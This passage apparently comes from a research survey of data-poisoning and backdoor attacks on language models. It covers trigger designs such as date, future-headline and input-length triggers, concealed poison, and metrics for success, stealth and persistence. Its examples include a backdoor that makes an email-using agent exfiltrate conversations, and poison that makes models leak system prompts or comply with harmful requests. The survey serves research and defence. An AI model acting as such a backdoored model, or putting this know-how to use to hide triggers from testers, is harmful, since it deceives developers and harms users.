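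The stop-sign attack, by contrast, does have a trigger function, because somebody has to put a yellow sticker on the sign. Defining the poison set as "stop signs with yellow stickers", with no trigger, would hide that step. It would also break Fendley and colleagues' definition, which makes the poison set a part of the original clean dataset, and that dataset contained no stickers. A reasonable rule is to call something a trigger function only if somebody makes the change, and to include any property the inputs already have in the description of the poison set.

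### Words, sentences and styles

The simplest triggers are fixed strings, such as the rare word "cf" used in early attacks on text classifiers. In *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2021) compared several attacks on BERT, a language model that the victim turns into a classifier. Two attacks that used rare words as triggers succeeded every time on film reviews, offensive posts and news articles.

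Rare words are also easy to remove. A defence called ONION deletes words that make a sentence less fluent, and it cut the success rates of these two attacks to 40% and 18%. Attackers have responded by using several trigger words at once or requiring a particular combination of them. Nearly all of these attacks insert or replace text, and Fendley and colleagues note that hardly anyone has studied attacks that delete it.

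A trigger can also be a whole sentence that differs from one input to the next. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021), a language model (the generator) writes a new sentence to follow each input and suit its context. The attacker can later set off the backdoor with any sentence from the same generator, so a defender has no fixed string to search for. Presumably the poisoned model has learned to recognise some feature of the generator's writing.

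Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, used sentence structure as the trigger instead of added text. They rewrote sentences to fit a rare pattern in which a subordinate clause comes before the main clause. "The match stopped because it rained" would become "Because it rained, the match stopped." When Gan and colleagues ran this attack, it succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on their three datasets, and ONION made almost no difference because there was no odd word to delete.

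Fendley and colleagues describe syntax and style as two versions of one "semantic" trigger and credit both to *Hidden Killer*. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) treats them as separate attacks. The style attack, StyleBkd, rewrites text to sound like the Bible or poetry and has a reported success rate above 90%. "Semantic" is also an odd name for either attack, since both try to change a text's form but keep its meaning.

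Poisoned text doesn't always keep the meaning of the original. Gan and colleagues compared poisoned film reviews with the originals using an automatic measure of similarity. Reviews with an inserted word scored 95, and reviews with altered syntax scored 68. Some reviews were fragments with no verb, and forcing one of these into the new syntax produced a strange sentence about something else.

Users can also set off a syntax trigger by accident, since anyone might begin a sentence with "because". The attacker can make this less common by choosing a rare pattern, but can't prevent it. A rare string such as "cf" is much less likely to appear by accident.

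### Concepts, dates and headlines

Chan, Tay and colleagues (2020) used a concept as the trigger in *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder*. Their method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a list of numbers and then turns the numbers back into text. They altered the numbers so that the resulting text contained a chosen concept, without fixing which words would express it.

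One attack used Asian ethnicity and the job of waitress as triggers, with the job standing in for gender. Its victims differ from those of most other attacks. A classifier that links an ethnic group with a particular label could treat people unfairly without anyone typing a secret phrase.

With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack made a classifier predict the target label more than 80% of the time. The classifier judged how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The test inputs had also gone through the autoencoder, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how the classifier would treat sentences that people wrote about the same subjects.

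The rewriting was also obvious. In the samples that Fendley and colleagues reproduce, a remark about a man's personality becomes a restaurant recommendation, which is still positive but has little else in common with the original. An attacker could hardly change somebody else's message this much without the writer noticing.

A trigger can also depend on when someone uses the model. Fendley and colleagues cite experiments by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which a model misbehaved when its input included a date after a chosen cutoff. Such a model could pass every test before release and change its behaviour months later. A tester who suspects this can check for it by putting a future date in the input.

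Price and colleagues (2024), whose work Fendley and colleagues also review, built a backdoor that doesn't need a date in the prompt. They trained the model to respond to headlines about events that took place after its training data ended. Changing the date in a prompt wouldn't reveal this backdoor. The developer would need headlines about events that haven't happened yet, and could only invent them.

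The backdoor with this more elaborate trigger was easier to remove. Fendley and colleagues report that fine-tuning on clean examples completely removed Price and colleagues' backdoor, but they list Hubinger and colleagues' work among the cases in which fine-tuning didn't reliably help. This may be because a written date is a simple cue, whereas recognising a headline as news from the future depends on what the model knows about the world. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so they don't prove that future events always make weak triggers.

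### Input length

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used a trigger that depends on the length of the input in tokens, not on what the text says. (Rui Wen, the lead author, is not the Wen of *Privacy Backdoors*.)

Length can work as a trigger because a language model uses information about word position, which differs between short and long texts. Without this information, the model could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

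Wen and colleagues tested three conditions for an input of length $L(x)$:

- **Threshold:** the backdoor activates if the input has at least $\tau$ tokens.
- **Band:** it activates if the length is between $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$.
- **Exact:** it activates only if the length is exactly $\tau$.

They poisoned the fine-tuning data of four open models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters, using inputs that were already the right length or that they had written to that length. In the basic experiments, the models sorted news articles into four categories, and the attacker wanted every triggered article put in one target category. Qwen-3 and Phi-4 put triggered articles there 100% of the time under all three conditions. Gemma-3 did so 96.9% of the time with an exact length and 99.5% with a threshold. A clean model would put about 25% of articles in the target category. Gemma-3's accuracy on untriggered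 articles fell by less than one percentage point with the exact-length trigger. Ninety poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of about 91%.

Wen and colleagues also tested what the model was responding to. They took inputs well below a threshold of 90 tokens and changed only the position numbers that the model received. When they added the same amount to every position, the model still chose the target category 24.2% of the time. Doubling the distance between neighbouring positions raised this rate to 81.7%, and tripling the distance raised it to 100%. Since the words stayed the same, the model was responding to the distance between positions, and the content of long articles can't explain the result.

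The trigger is imprecise. In another experiment, the backdoored model was meant to reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, once the input reached 64 tokens. It did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens, but not every time until 67. The leaked prompts had not appeared in the poisoned data, so the model had learned to copy whatever system prompt it was given.

A conversation can also cross the threshold without anyone intending it. Wen and colleagues trained a model that could call an email tool, and planted a backdoor that made the model send the conversation to the attacker once the conversation was long enough. They then simulated ordinary conversations.

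| Length of the conversation | Trials | Model produced the email command | Email contained the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% | 37% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 78.1% | 75% |

The highest rates come from only 32 trials, and the researchers counted a leak as correct if its first 30 tokens matched. The attack also requires the software around the model to carry out the command without asking the user. Wen and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because the attack sometimes failed even in the longest conversations and its practical effect would depend on the model and that software.

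A trigger based on length doesn't fit neatly into Fendley and colleagues' division between concrete specifications and meta-functions. Counting tokens is as mechanical as searching for a word, but the attacker inserts no particular string, and the count doesn't depend on the text's meaning. A trigger that is less like a fixed string therefore isn't necessarily harder to define or to learn.

### Identity triggers

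Fendley and colleagues say an attack has an identity trigger if the attacker doesn't change the inputs once the model is in use. The name comes from the identity function, $\mathcal T(x)=x$, which returns its input unchanged. The slanted chatbot has an identity trigger, and so does the length-triggered backdoor when the conversation gets longer without the attacker's involvement.

A backdoor with an identity trigger still activates only under a condition, such as a topic or a length, but the attacker relies on inputs that already meet it. The clean training data may also contain such inputs, with honest answers that teach the model the opposite of what the attacker wants. Wen and colleagues tested this by adding 100 correctly labelled examples that met their length conditions. The attack's success rate fell to 78% when the condition was an exact length, but only to 95% when it was a length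 threshold. The model could learn the threshold from examples of many lengths, but the exact condition from only one.

Gan and colleagues call their attack "triggerless", and its condition is unusually narrow. The attacker picks one sentence that the victim's classifier will later process and a wrong label for the classifier to give it. The attacker then applies the *Poison Frogs* method to text, taking training sentences that correctly carry that label and replacing some words with synonyms to bring the model's representation of them closer to that of the chosen sentence.

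Gan and colleagues made 300 attempts on each dataset. With the smaller version of BERT, 98% of attempts succeeded on film reviews, 99% on offensive posts and 92.8% on news articles. About 40 poisoned sentences were enough for film reviews. As in the easier *Poison Frogs* experiments, the victim kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it. This helps the attacker, because the victim's training doesn't change the representations the attacker worked with.

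These percentages measure something different from the others. A 98% success rate for a trigger word means that one poisoned model misclassified 98% of the inputs containing that word. In Gan and colleagues' experiments, it means that 98% of separate attacks each changed the label of one sentence. An attacker who wanted to change the labels of a thousand different reviews would need another method, though Gan and colleagues suggest that the attacker could reword new sentences to resemble the one originally targeted.

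It's debatable whether this is a backdoor. Goldblum and colleagues put *Poison Frogs* among training-only attacks, and the same reasoning would apply here. Gan and colleagues define a backdoor more loosely, and under their definition the condition is that the input is the chosen sentence.

In different places, Fendley and colleagues group the attack with those that use synonyms as the trigger, those that use identity triggers, and those that use a concept in natural data to define the poison set. Only the identity trigger fits. The synonyms appear in the training examples, not in the sentence the attacker wants to affect, and that sentence is a single target rather than a concept.

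### A trigger missing from the training data

Most backdoor attacks show the model the trigger during training and again afterwards. But poisoned training examples can change the model in the way the attacker wants without containing the trigger.

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* with a sentiment classifier that they wanted to label any sentence mentioning a new James Bond film as positive. They could have added negative sentences about the film with positive labels, but a victim who noticed the problem could find these by searching for the title. Wallace and colleagues instead used an algorithm to look for other wordings that would affect the model similarly, and none of the resulting examples shared even a fragment of a word with the title.

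Concealment made the attack weaker. In a dataset of about 67,000 examples, fifty poisoned examples that included the title gave a success rate of 100%, while fifty that left it out gave 49%. Accuracy on other sentences fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points in these experiments. The published examples are barely grammatical, so a person reading the data might notice them even though a search for the title wouldn't find them.

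Wallace and colleagues also tried to make a text generator, which they fine-tuned on about 50,000 Reddit comments, write negatively about the iPhone. When they used 150 poisoned examples that never named the phone, people judged nearly 20% of its texts about the iPhone negative. In a third experiment, they made a translation system turn "iced coffee" into "hot coffee", but they had to let the poisoned examples share one word with the phrase.

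A defender who ranked the training data by how unusual each sentence was, or by how close it was to the misclassified ones, could easily find about half the poisoned examples, but had to inspect a large part of the dataset to find 90%.

Goldblum and colleagues describe a similar attack on image models. It slightly alters ordinary pictures so that the network represents them much like pictures with a trigger. A person who looks through the training set never sees the trigger.

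Fendley and colleagues say that an attacker may use different triggers during training and at test time, but their formulas have only one trigger function, $\mathcal T$. Two functions, $\mathcal T_{\text{train}}$ and $\mathcal T_{\text{test}}$, would describe these attacks better.

| Attack | What the attacker does to training inputs | What the attacker does to inputs in use |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | Adds a sticker | Adds a sticker |
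| Gan and colleagues | Swaps words for synonyms | Nothing |
| Wallace and colleagues | Adds text that avoids the trigger phrase | Nothing, since other people mention the phrase |
| Wen and colleagues, conversation that grows by itself | Selects or writes inputs of the right length | Nothing |

A defender who searches the training data for a trigger assumes that $\mathcal T_{\text{train}}$ and $\mathcal T_{\text{test}}$ are the same. This is true for the stop-sign attack, but for the other three the defender would be looking for the wrong thing.

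The table also shows a gap between Wallace and colleagues' threat model and their test. They had in mind a company that analyses what ordinary people write about a product, but they measured success on the sentiment classifier by replacing the main noun phrase in each of 100 negative sentences with the trigger phrase. The resulting sentences make sense but may not resemble what people would write about the film, which is a milder form of the soup problem.

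### Who supplies the trigger?

Wen and colleagues complain that research on backdoors often leaves unclear who sets the behaviour off. They note that researchers commonly assume the attacker and the user are the same person or work together. They distinguish this "colluding" user from one who knows nothing about the attack. The trigger could also come from the environment, as with dates and news, so that no person chooses it.

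The attacker can set off the behaviour by typing a secret word into the chatbot, as in Rando and Tramèr's attack on human feedback. The trigger can be as rare as the attacker likes, so ordinary users won't discover it. But the attacker needs access to the model after its release, and the company can log what people type, filter strange inputs and close accounts. A low success rate may matter less here, because the attacker can try again.

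**An unwitting user.** The attacker needs no access at all once training is over. The trigger has to be something people really type, such as a politician's name or a question about a phone. A rough estimate of the number of affected answers is

$$\text{affected answers}=N\times r\times\text{ASR}$$

where $N$ is the number of requests and $r$ is the share of them that contain the trigger. If a chatbot receives a million questions a day, 0.2% are about the politician and 40% of those get slanted answers, it gives 800 slanted answers a day. A backdoor that always works but depends on a string nobody types gives none. The usual success rate covers only triggered inputs, so it leaves out $r$ entirely.

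A common trigger also makes the attack easier to notice, because it affects more answers. An attacker who uses one therefore has reason to choose behaviour that looks innocent in a single answer, such as a slight slant, over behaviour that looks like a fault.

**The environment.** When a date sets off a backdoor, $r$ can jump from 0 to nearly 1 overnight for every copy of the model. Watching the model before that date gives no warning. The attacker also can't easily cancel the attack or limit it to chosen victims. Conversation length is a milder trigger because long conversations occur every day and a developer can test them in advance. Wen and colleagues suggest giving a model texts with similar meanings but different lengths and looking for sudden changes in its behaviour.

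These cases can overlap. An attacker might put a trigger on a web page that an agent later reads while working for someone else. The attacker wrote the trigger, but the user's task led the agent to read it. Filtering what users type wouldn't stop this attack, because the trigger is on the web page.

Counting affected answers doesn't measure the risk, because some answers do more harm than others. One answer that helps a criminal build a weapon could matter more than 800 unfriendly remarks about a politician. But a company that knows who supplies the trigger can work out where to look, how much warning to expect, and whether the number of victims depends on the attacker's effort or on the model's popularity.

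Fendley and colleagues' scheme has no separate entry for where the trigger comes from. Under deployment, it records whether the attacker uses an identity trigger, which leaves the inputs unchanged. If the attacker doesn't alter the inputs, the trigger could come from a user or from the date. If the attacker does alter them, it could be by typing into the chatbot or by planting text on a web page.

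One could argue that a trigger's description usually shows whether someone must activate it deliberately. Nobody types a nonsense string by accident, and a future date arrives without anyone's help. The length trigger is an exception, because an attacker can reach the same threshold by writing a long message on purpose, and a user can reach it unknowingly in a long conversation. Wen and colleagues recommend an exact length when an attacker can count tokens and adjust the message, and a threshold when activation depends on a user who doesn't know the trigger exists.

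## How an attack on a text generator is measured

Researchers who poison a road-sign classifier can report how often it misclassifies signs that carry the trigger and how accurate it is on ordinary signs. If they poison a chatbot to slant its answers about a politician, they also have to decide how slanted an answer must be to count, how many times to ask each question, and who judges the answers.

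Fendley and colleagues propose a threat model with six metrics: attack success rate, clean performance, stealthiness, efficiency, persistence and clean label. Later in the paper they define seven, because they split stealthiness into one metric for inputs and another for models.

### Attack success rate

For a classifier, the attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label, as in *WeDef* (2022), a paper on defending text classifiers. *BFClass* (2021), another paper on such defenses, notes that successful attacks typically score above 90%. Yan and colleagues made 40% of a model's answers about Joe Biden negative, which would count as a failure by that standard.

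For a text generator, the ASR is still an average over triggered inputs, but each answer can score anywhere from 0 to 1 for how strongly it shows the behaviour the attacker wants.

Suppose a researcher asks the slanted chatbot five questions about the politician, and a scoring model rates the hostility of its answers as 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The average is 0.54, so the ASR is 54%. If the researcher instead counts every answer that scores at least 0.5 as a success, the ASR is 60%. With a cutoff of 0.8, it is 20%.

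The cutoff can also change which of two attacks looks stronger. If all five answers from a second chatbot score 0.55, its average is almost the same as the first chatbot's, but its ASR is 100% with the lower cutoff and 0% with the higher one. If researchers publish the individual scores, readers can apply their own cutoff.

An attack's average success rate over several tasks depends on the mix of tasks. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, made models classify negative texts as positive when the texts mentioned James Bond. They tested the models on thirteen tasks not used in training, four about sentiment and nine about toxic language. In one comparison, poisoned examples chosen at random succeeded 83.8% of the time on the sentiment tasks and 37.7% on the toxicity tasks, while examples chosen by a scoring method succeeded about 70%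 of the time on both. The average over the thirteen tasks was therefore about 70% for the scoring method and 52% for random selection. With nine sentiment tasks and four toxicity tasks, both averages would have been about 70%.

### One answer or many

A model can give a different answer each time it gets the same question. Suppose each answer has an 8% chance of being slanted, and a researcher counts a question as a success if any of 32 answers is slanted. The chance of success is then

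$$1-(1-0.08)^{32}\approx 0.93$$

The 8% and the 93% describe the same model. An ordinary user who asks once faces the 8% risk, while the 93% matters to an attacker who can keep asking and recognise a success, such as someone using a secret phrase to get help with a crime.

A reader can't convert one figure into the other without knowing how success varies between questions. The calculation assumes that every question has the same 8% chance and that the answers are independent. If 8% of the questions always produced slanted answers and the rest never did, asking each question 32 times would still give a rate of 8%. Repeated sampling also raises the rate for a clean model. If each of its answers has a 1% chance of counting as slanted, the chance that at least one of 32 does is about 28%.

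Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, measured an attack that makes a model reveal its prompt. They sampled ten answers, scored each by how much of the prompt it reproduced in the right order, and kept the highest score. This makes sense for an attacker who can query the model repeatedly, but it slightly overstates the attack's success, because the researchers knew the prompt and could identify the best answer. An attacker would have to guess which of the ten was most complete.

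### Depending on a judge

Researchers usually need another model to score the answers. To detect gibberish, Zhang and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how badly a judge model predicts a text. For a text of *T* tokens it is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity under Llama-3-8B-Instruct was above 100. A perplexity of 100 means that model assigned the answer's tokens a typical probability of 1%. Souly and colleagues measured a similar backdoor by the average rise in perplexity when they added the trigger to 300 test prompts, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

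The two results aren't comparable, because one is a share of answers and the other is an average rise in perplexity. An average rise of 200 could mean that perplexity rose by 200 for every answer, or that it rose by 1,000 for a fifth of them and didn't change for the rest. Perplexity can also be low for a useless answer, such as a page of one repeated phrase, because each repetition is easy to predict.

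A judge's mistakes affect the success rate in a predictable way if we know how often it makes them. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of slanted answers and wrongly flags 5% of fair ones. If a chatbot slants 10% of its answers, the judge will report 13.5%, and for a chatbot that never slants its answers it will report 5%. In general, if *p* is the true rate, *s* the share of slanted answers the judge recognises and *f* the share of fair answers it wrongly flags, then

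$$\text{measured rate}=sp+f(1-p)$$

Researchers can estimate *s* and *f* by having people check a sample, then solve for *p*. The sample needs to include answers from both the poisoned model and the clean one, because a judge may make different mistakes on unusual text.

Souly and colleagues partly avoided this problem by choosing a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They argue that measuring this switch is objective and depends little on how capable the model is. But for a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests, they used GPT-4o to decide whether each answer was a refusal.

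Even without a judge model, the choice of success condition can determine whether an attack appears to work. In a second attack, Wan and colleagues trained models to repeat the trigger phrase instead of doing the task. The poisoned model often produced a single character or nothing, and its outputs averaged two characters, compared with 27 for a clean model. A researcher who counted repetitions of the phrase would have recorded many failures, but Wan and colleagues measured the loss of performance and found an average drop of 39.3 points across the settings they tried.

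The same triggered inputs lowered a clean model's score by 8.1 points. Replacing a name in an article with "James Bond" can change the correct summary, so even a perfect summariser would lose points against the old reference. The poisoned model's score fell by 10.6 points when the poison was spread over only two training tasks, so the attack itself accounted for only about 2.5 of those points.

### Clean performance

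For a classifier, clean performance is usually accuracy on ordinary test samples. Fendley and colleagues generalise this to a clean performance metric (CPM):

$$\text{CPM}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D_c^{\text{test}}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D_c^{\text{test}}}\text{CPF}\big(M_p(x),y\big)$$

Here $\mathcal D_c^{\text{test}}$ is the clean test set and CPF is a function that scores one output. A chatbot answers questions, writes summaries and refuses dangerous requests, and poisoning could damage one of these abilities without affecting the others. Fendley and colleagues therefore allow several such metrics for one model. Researchers have measured fluency with perplexity, summaries with ROUGE and bias with shifts in political leaning.

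An experiment by Souly and colleagues illustrates why one figure isn't enough. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, to make it comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They compared the poisoned model with the original and with one fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without poison. Each test had 100 questions.

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
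|---|---|---|---|
| Easier science questions, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| Harder science questions, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| Everyday physical reasoning, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful, refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

The poisoned model scored 20 points lower than the original model on the easier science questions. But it scored 25 points higher than the model fine-tuned without poison, so the poison probably didn't cause the loss. Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned model kept more of its abilities because its training data was more varied. Some of the loss came from the answer format, because the fine-tuned models had trouble replying with just the letter of the correct option.

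In the last row, the poisoned model refused more harmless requests than either of the other models, a change the knowledge tests would not detect. With only 100 requests, though, the ten-point gap between the two fine-tuned models could be due to chance.

Souly and colleagues also measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but incorrect trigger on which the model behaves normally. In one set of pretraining experiments, the backdoor did not affect the model's behaviour on inputs without a trigger, but similar triggers sometimes activated it. Further training on clean data quickly made these false activations less common. Tests that used only ordinary prompts would not have revealed the backdoor before or after this training.

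All these measures cover only inputs that somebody thought to test. Suppose poisoning makes a chatbot mishandle one ordinary question in 10,000. A test of 100 random questions has about a 1% chance of including such a question. Even if it does, one bad answer will hardly change the average score.

When an attack uses an identity trigger, meaning the attacker leaves the input unchanged, researchers also have to decide which inputs count as clean. For the slanted chatbot, questions about the politician clearly don't, but questions about the politician's party or closest ally might. If researchers put these questions in the clean test set, any slant in the answers lowers clean performance, but if they leave them out of both test sets, the slant isn't measured.

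### Clean and dirty labels

Papers on classifiers usually treat "clean label" as a yes-or-no property, and call an attack dirty-label if a human would reject the poisoned labels. Fendley and colleagues propose measuring it as human label disagreement (HLD):

$$\text{HLD}=\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal P(\mathcal D_p^{\text{train}})}\mathbb I_h\big(\mathcal L(y),x\big)$$

$\mathcal D_p^{\text{train}}$ is the set of training examples the attacker selects, and $\mathcal P$ applies the trigger function $\mathcal T$ and the label function $\mathcal L$ to them. The indicator $\mathbb I_h$ is 1 if a label matches the one a human would give, and 0 otherwise.

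This formula has three faults. It counts agreement, although its name refers to disagreement. It gives a total instead of a share, so a poison set can score higher just by being larger. It also applies $\mathcal L$ twice, because $\mathcal P$ has already changed the labels.

The third fault can make the formula useless. Suppose an attacker takes 50 negative reviews and labels them positive, using a function $\mathcal L$ that swaps the two labels. Applying $\mathcal L$ again turns "positive" back into "negative", which is what a human would say, so the formula gives 50. A clean-label attack with 50 correctly labelled reviews also gets 50. A corrected version is

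$$\text{HLD}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D_p^{\text{train}}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D_p^{\text{train}}}\Big(1-\mathbb I_h\big(\mathcal L(y),\mathcal T(x)\big)\Big)$$

This gives 100% for the mislabelled reviews and 0% for the correctly labelled ones. Altered labels also distort Fendley and colleagues' untargeted ASR, as in the stop-sign example. They don't affect ASR when the attacker wants a particular label or a meta-task, because those success functions don't use the reference label.

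The corrected formula still needs a different indicator for text generation, because requiring an exact match would count almost every summary as dirty. It is more sensible to replace $\mathbb I_h$ with the share of reviewers who accept the response. If half of the reviewers accept a one-sided but accurate answer about a politician, that example counts as half clean.

Such reviews take a lot of work. Fendley and colleagues note that researchers usually just limit how visibly they change an example, assuming that the correct label stays the same if the change is hard to notice or preserves the meaning.

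Clean labels make an attack harder to notice but usually weaker. Wan and colleagues tested clean-label and dirty-label attacks on T5 models during instruction tuning. They trained on ten datasets with about 500 examples each and spread the poison over five of them. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training data, the dirty-label attack made models misclassify 92.8% of negative texts about James Bond as positive. The clean-label attack reached 55.6% with 100 examples, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400. A smaller model, with 770 million parameters, reached only 24.8%.

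These models could generate text, but the tasks in this experiment had fixed labels, so Wan and colleagues could check whether a label was correct. They removed mislabelled examples by hand. Many of the remaining clean-label texts were only mildly positive, so another reader might have labelled some of them differently.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Trigger Word Insertion*, found a larger gap in an older setting, text classification with BERT. Their dirty-label attack reached an ASR above 90% by poisoning 0.145% of a film-review dataset, while their clean-label attack needed to poison 1.5% of the training data. They used trigger words that a clean classifier was already sensitive to, such as "wonderful" for film reviews. Adding "wonderful" to a negative review may sway an unpoisoned classifier too, so poisoning might not account for all of either success rate.

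A label check also covers only one example at a time, so a reviewer could accept each of 100 positive texts about James Bond without noticing that the dataset contained suspiciously many of them.

### Efficiency

To measure an attack's efficiency, Fendley and colleagues start from the poison rate:

$$\text{PR}=\frac{|\mathcal D_p^{\text{train}}|}{|\mathcal D^{\text{train}}|}$$

Researchers typically plot the attack success rate (ASR) at several poison rates. In one attack that Fendley and colleagues reproduce as an example, the ASR rose steeply as the poison rate went from 1% to 5%, then stayed roughly level up to 40%. Clean accuracy usually falls by only a percentage point or two as the poison rate rises.

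This definition is much the same for classifiers and text generators, but the units can differ. For a classifier, the rate is normally a share of examples. For pretraining, it is often a share of tokens, which differs from the share of documents if poisoned documents are longer or shorter than average. The rate also doesn't reflect how many times the model trains on each example. Wan and colleagues made ten passes through the data, so their model trained on each of the 100 poisoned examples ten times. The dirty-label attack succeeded 92.8% of the time after ten passes, but only 21.4% after two.

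The poisoning rate depends heavily on the size of the dataset. Zeng and colleagues used ten poisoned examples in each of two datasets, which was 0.145% of the film reviews but only 0.008% of a much larger collection of news articles. The attacker did the same amount of work in both cases, but the second attack looks 18 times as efficient when measured by rate.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total.

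The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table below shows how small a share of the training data this was when the models trained on the standard amount of text.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
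| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

At every model size, 250 or 500 poisoned documents were enough for the trigger to raise average perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, far above the researchers' success threshold of 50. The attack failed with 100. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500. Larger models generally learn more from each example, which may offset the larger amount of clean text in their training data.

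Souly and colleagues then tested the backdoor that switches output from English to German on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. To save money, they resumed its pretraining from the halfway point. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% and found that the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

Models learn from data in batches and update their weights after each one. The way poisoned examples were spread across batches made some difference. When Souly and colleagues packed many into the same batch, the attack took more of them to succeed. They suggest that it requires a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, but they didn't test this directly. An attacker who publishes web pages couldn't control the batches anyway.

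They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. For the backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The required poison rate therefore fell from 5–9% of the smallest dataset to less than 0.1% of the largest.

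The number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as the size of the dataset changes, but other changes can affect it a lot. When Souly and colleagues reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, to a sixteenth of its highest value, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed about 90 poisoned examples instead of 20 to pass 80%. The figure of 250 documents comes from testing one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A more complicated backdoor, such as one that makes an agent take a harmful action only in certain circumstances, might need more.

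### A number or a percentage?

An attacker who writes web pages has a budget measured in documents. If a developer doubles its training data, the attacker needs to write more only if the attack depends on the poisoned share of the data.

When an attacker controls part of a source, the share of the data they poison can be a better measure than the number of poisoned examples. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could poison more than 0.1% of a pretraining dataset through Wikipedia alone. They start from an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the data used for OLMo, an open model, so the attacker could poison nearly 0.3% of that data. Similarly, an annotator who does 2% of the work supplies 2% of the preference data, however large the dataset becomes.

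The share of poisoned documents also affects the chance of detection. If 0.1% of documents are poisoned, someone who reads 1,000 at random has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. For the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiment, with 250 poisoned documents among roughly 155 million, the same sample has about a 0.16% chance of including one. If an attack needs no more poisoned documents as the dataset grows, random inspection becomes less likely to find them.

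Zhang and colleagues set the amount of poison as a share of the training data, but they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so they couldn't separate the effect of the share from that of the number of poisoned tokens. Their gibberish attack clearly worked at a poison rate of 0.001%, or a million tokens, and had no clear effect at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with about 168,000 poisoned tokens and succeeded with 420,000. The two studies used different kinds of poisoned text and tested the models at different stages, so their results agree only approximately, but both suggest that this backdoor needs somewhere between a hundred thousand and a million poisoned tokens.

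### Persistence

For a classifier, researchers typically measure persistence by training the poisoned model on clean labelled examples and testing the trigger again. Fendley and colleagues define it more generally. If $\delta$ is a change to the poisoned model $M_p$, such as fine-tuning or a defence, then

$$\text{Persistence}_\delta=\text{ASR}\big(\delta(M_p)\big)$$

An attack therefore has no single persistence value, because the value depends on the defence $\delta$. Fendley and colleagues report that nearly all the attacks tested against ONION, which removes odd words, remained effective. But all four papers that tried removing some of the model's weights or mixing in clean ones found that these defences worked. Surviving ONION is therefore only weak evidence that an attack is persistent.

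The formula also leaves out the effect of $\delta$ on the rest of the model. Deleting all the weights would bring the ASR to zero, so researchers also need to report clean performance after the change. The formula doesn't cover defences that act before the model is finished, such as Wan and colleagues' early stopping of training. Stopping after two passes cut the ASR to 21.4% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5%.

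Zhang and colleagues used a realistic $\delta$ to test whether pretraining poison survives the training that turns a model into a chatbot. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety, followed by direct preference optimisation. The attacker knew nothing about these later stages, including the chat template. The poisoned documents imitated conversations in the templates of five other models.

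| What the attacker wanted | Measure | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Share of answers with perplexity above 100 | Up to 100% |
| The model's prompt after a trigger | Share of the prompt revealed, including the best of ten answers | More than a handwritten attack got from clean models, except at the smallest size |
| Help with harmful requests after a trigger | Share of answers a safety classifier called unsafe | No consistent difference from clean models |
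| Preference for a product or a false fact, without a trigger | Share of comparisons in which the attacker's answer was more probable | Consistently higher than in clean models |

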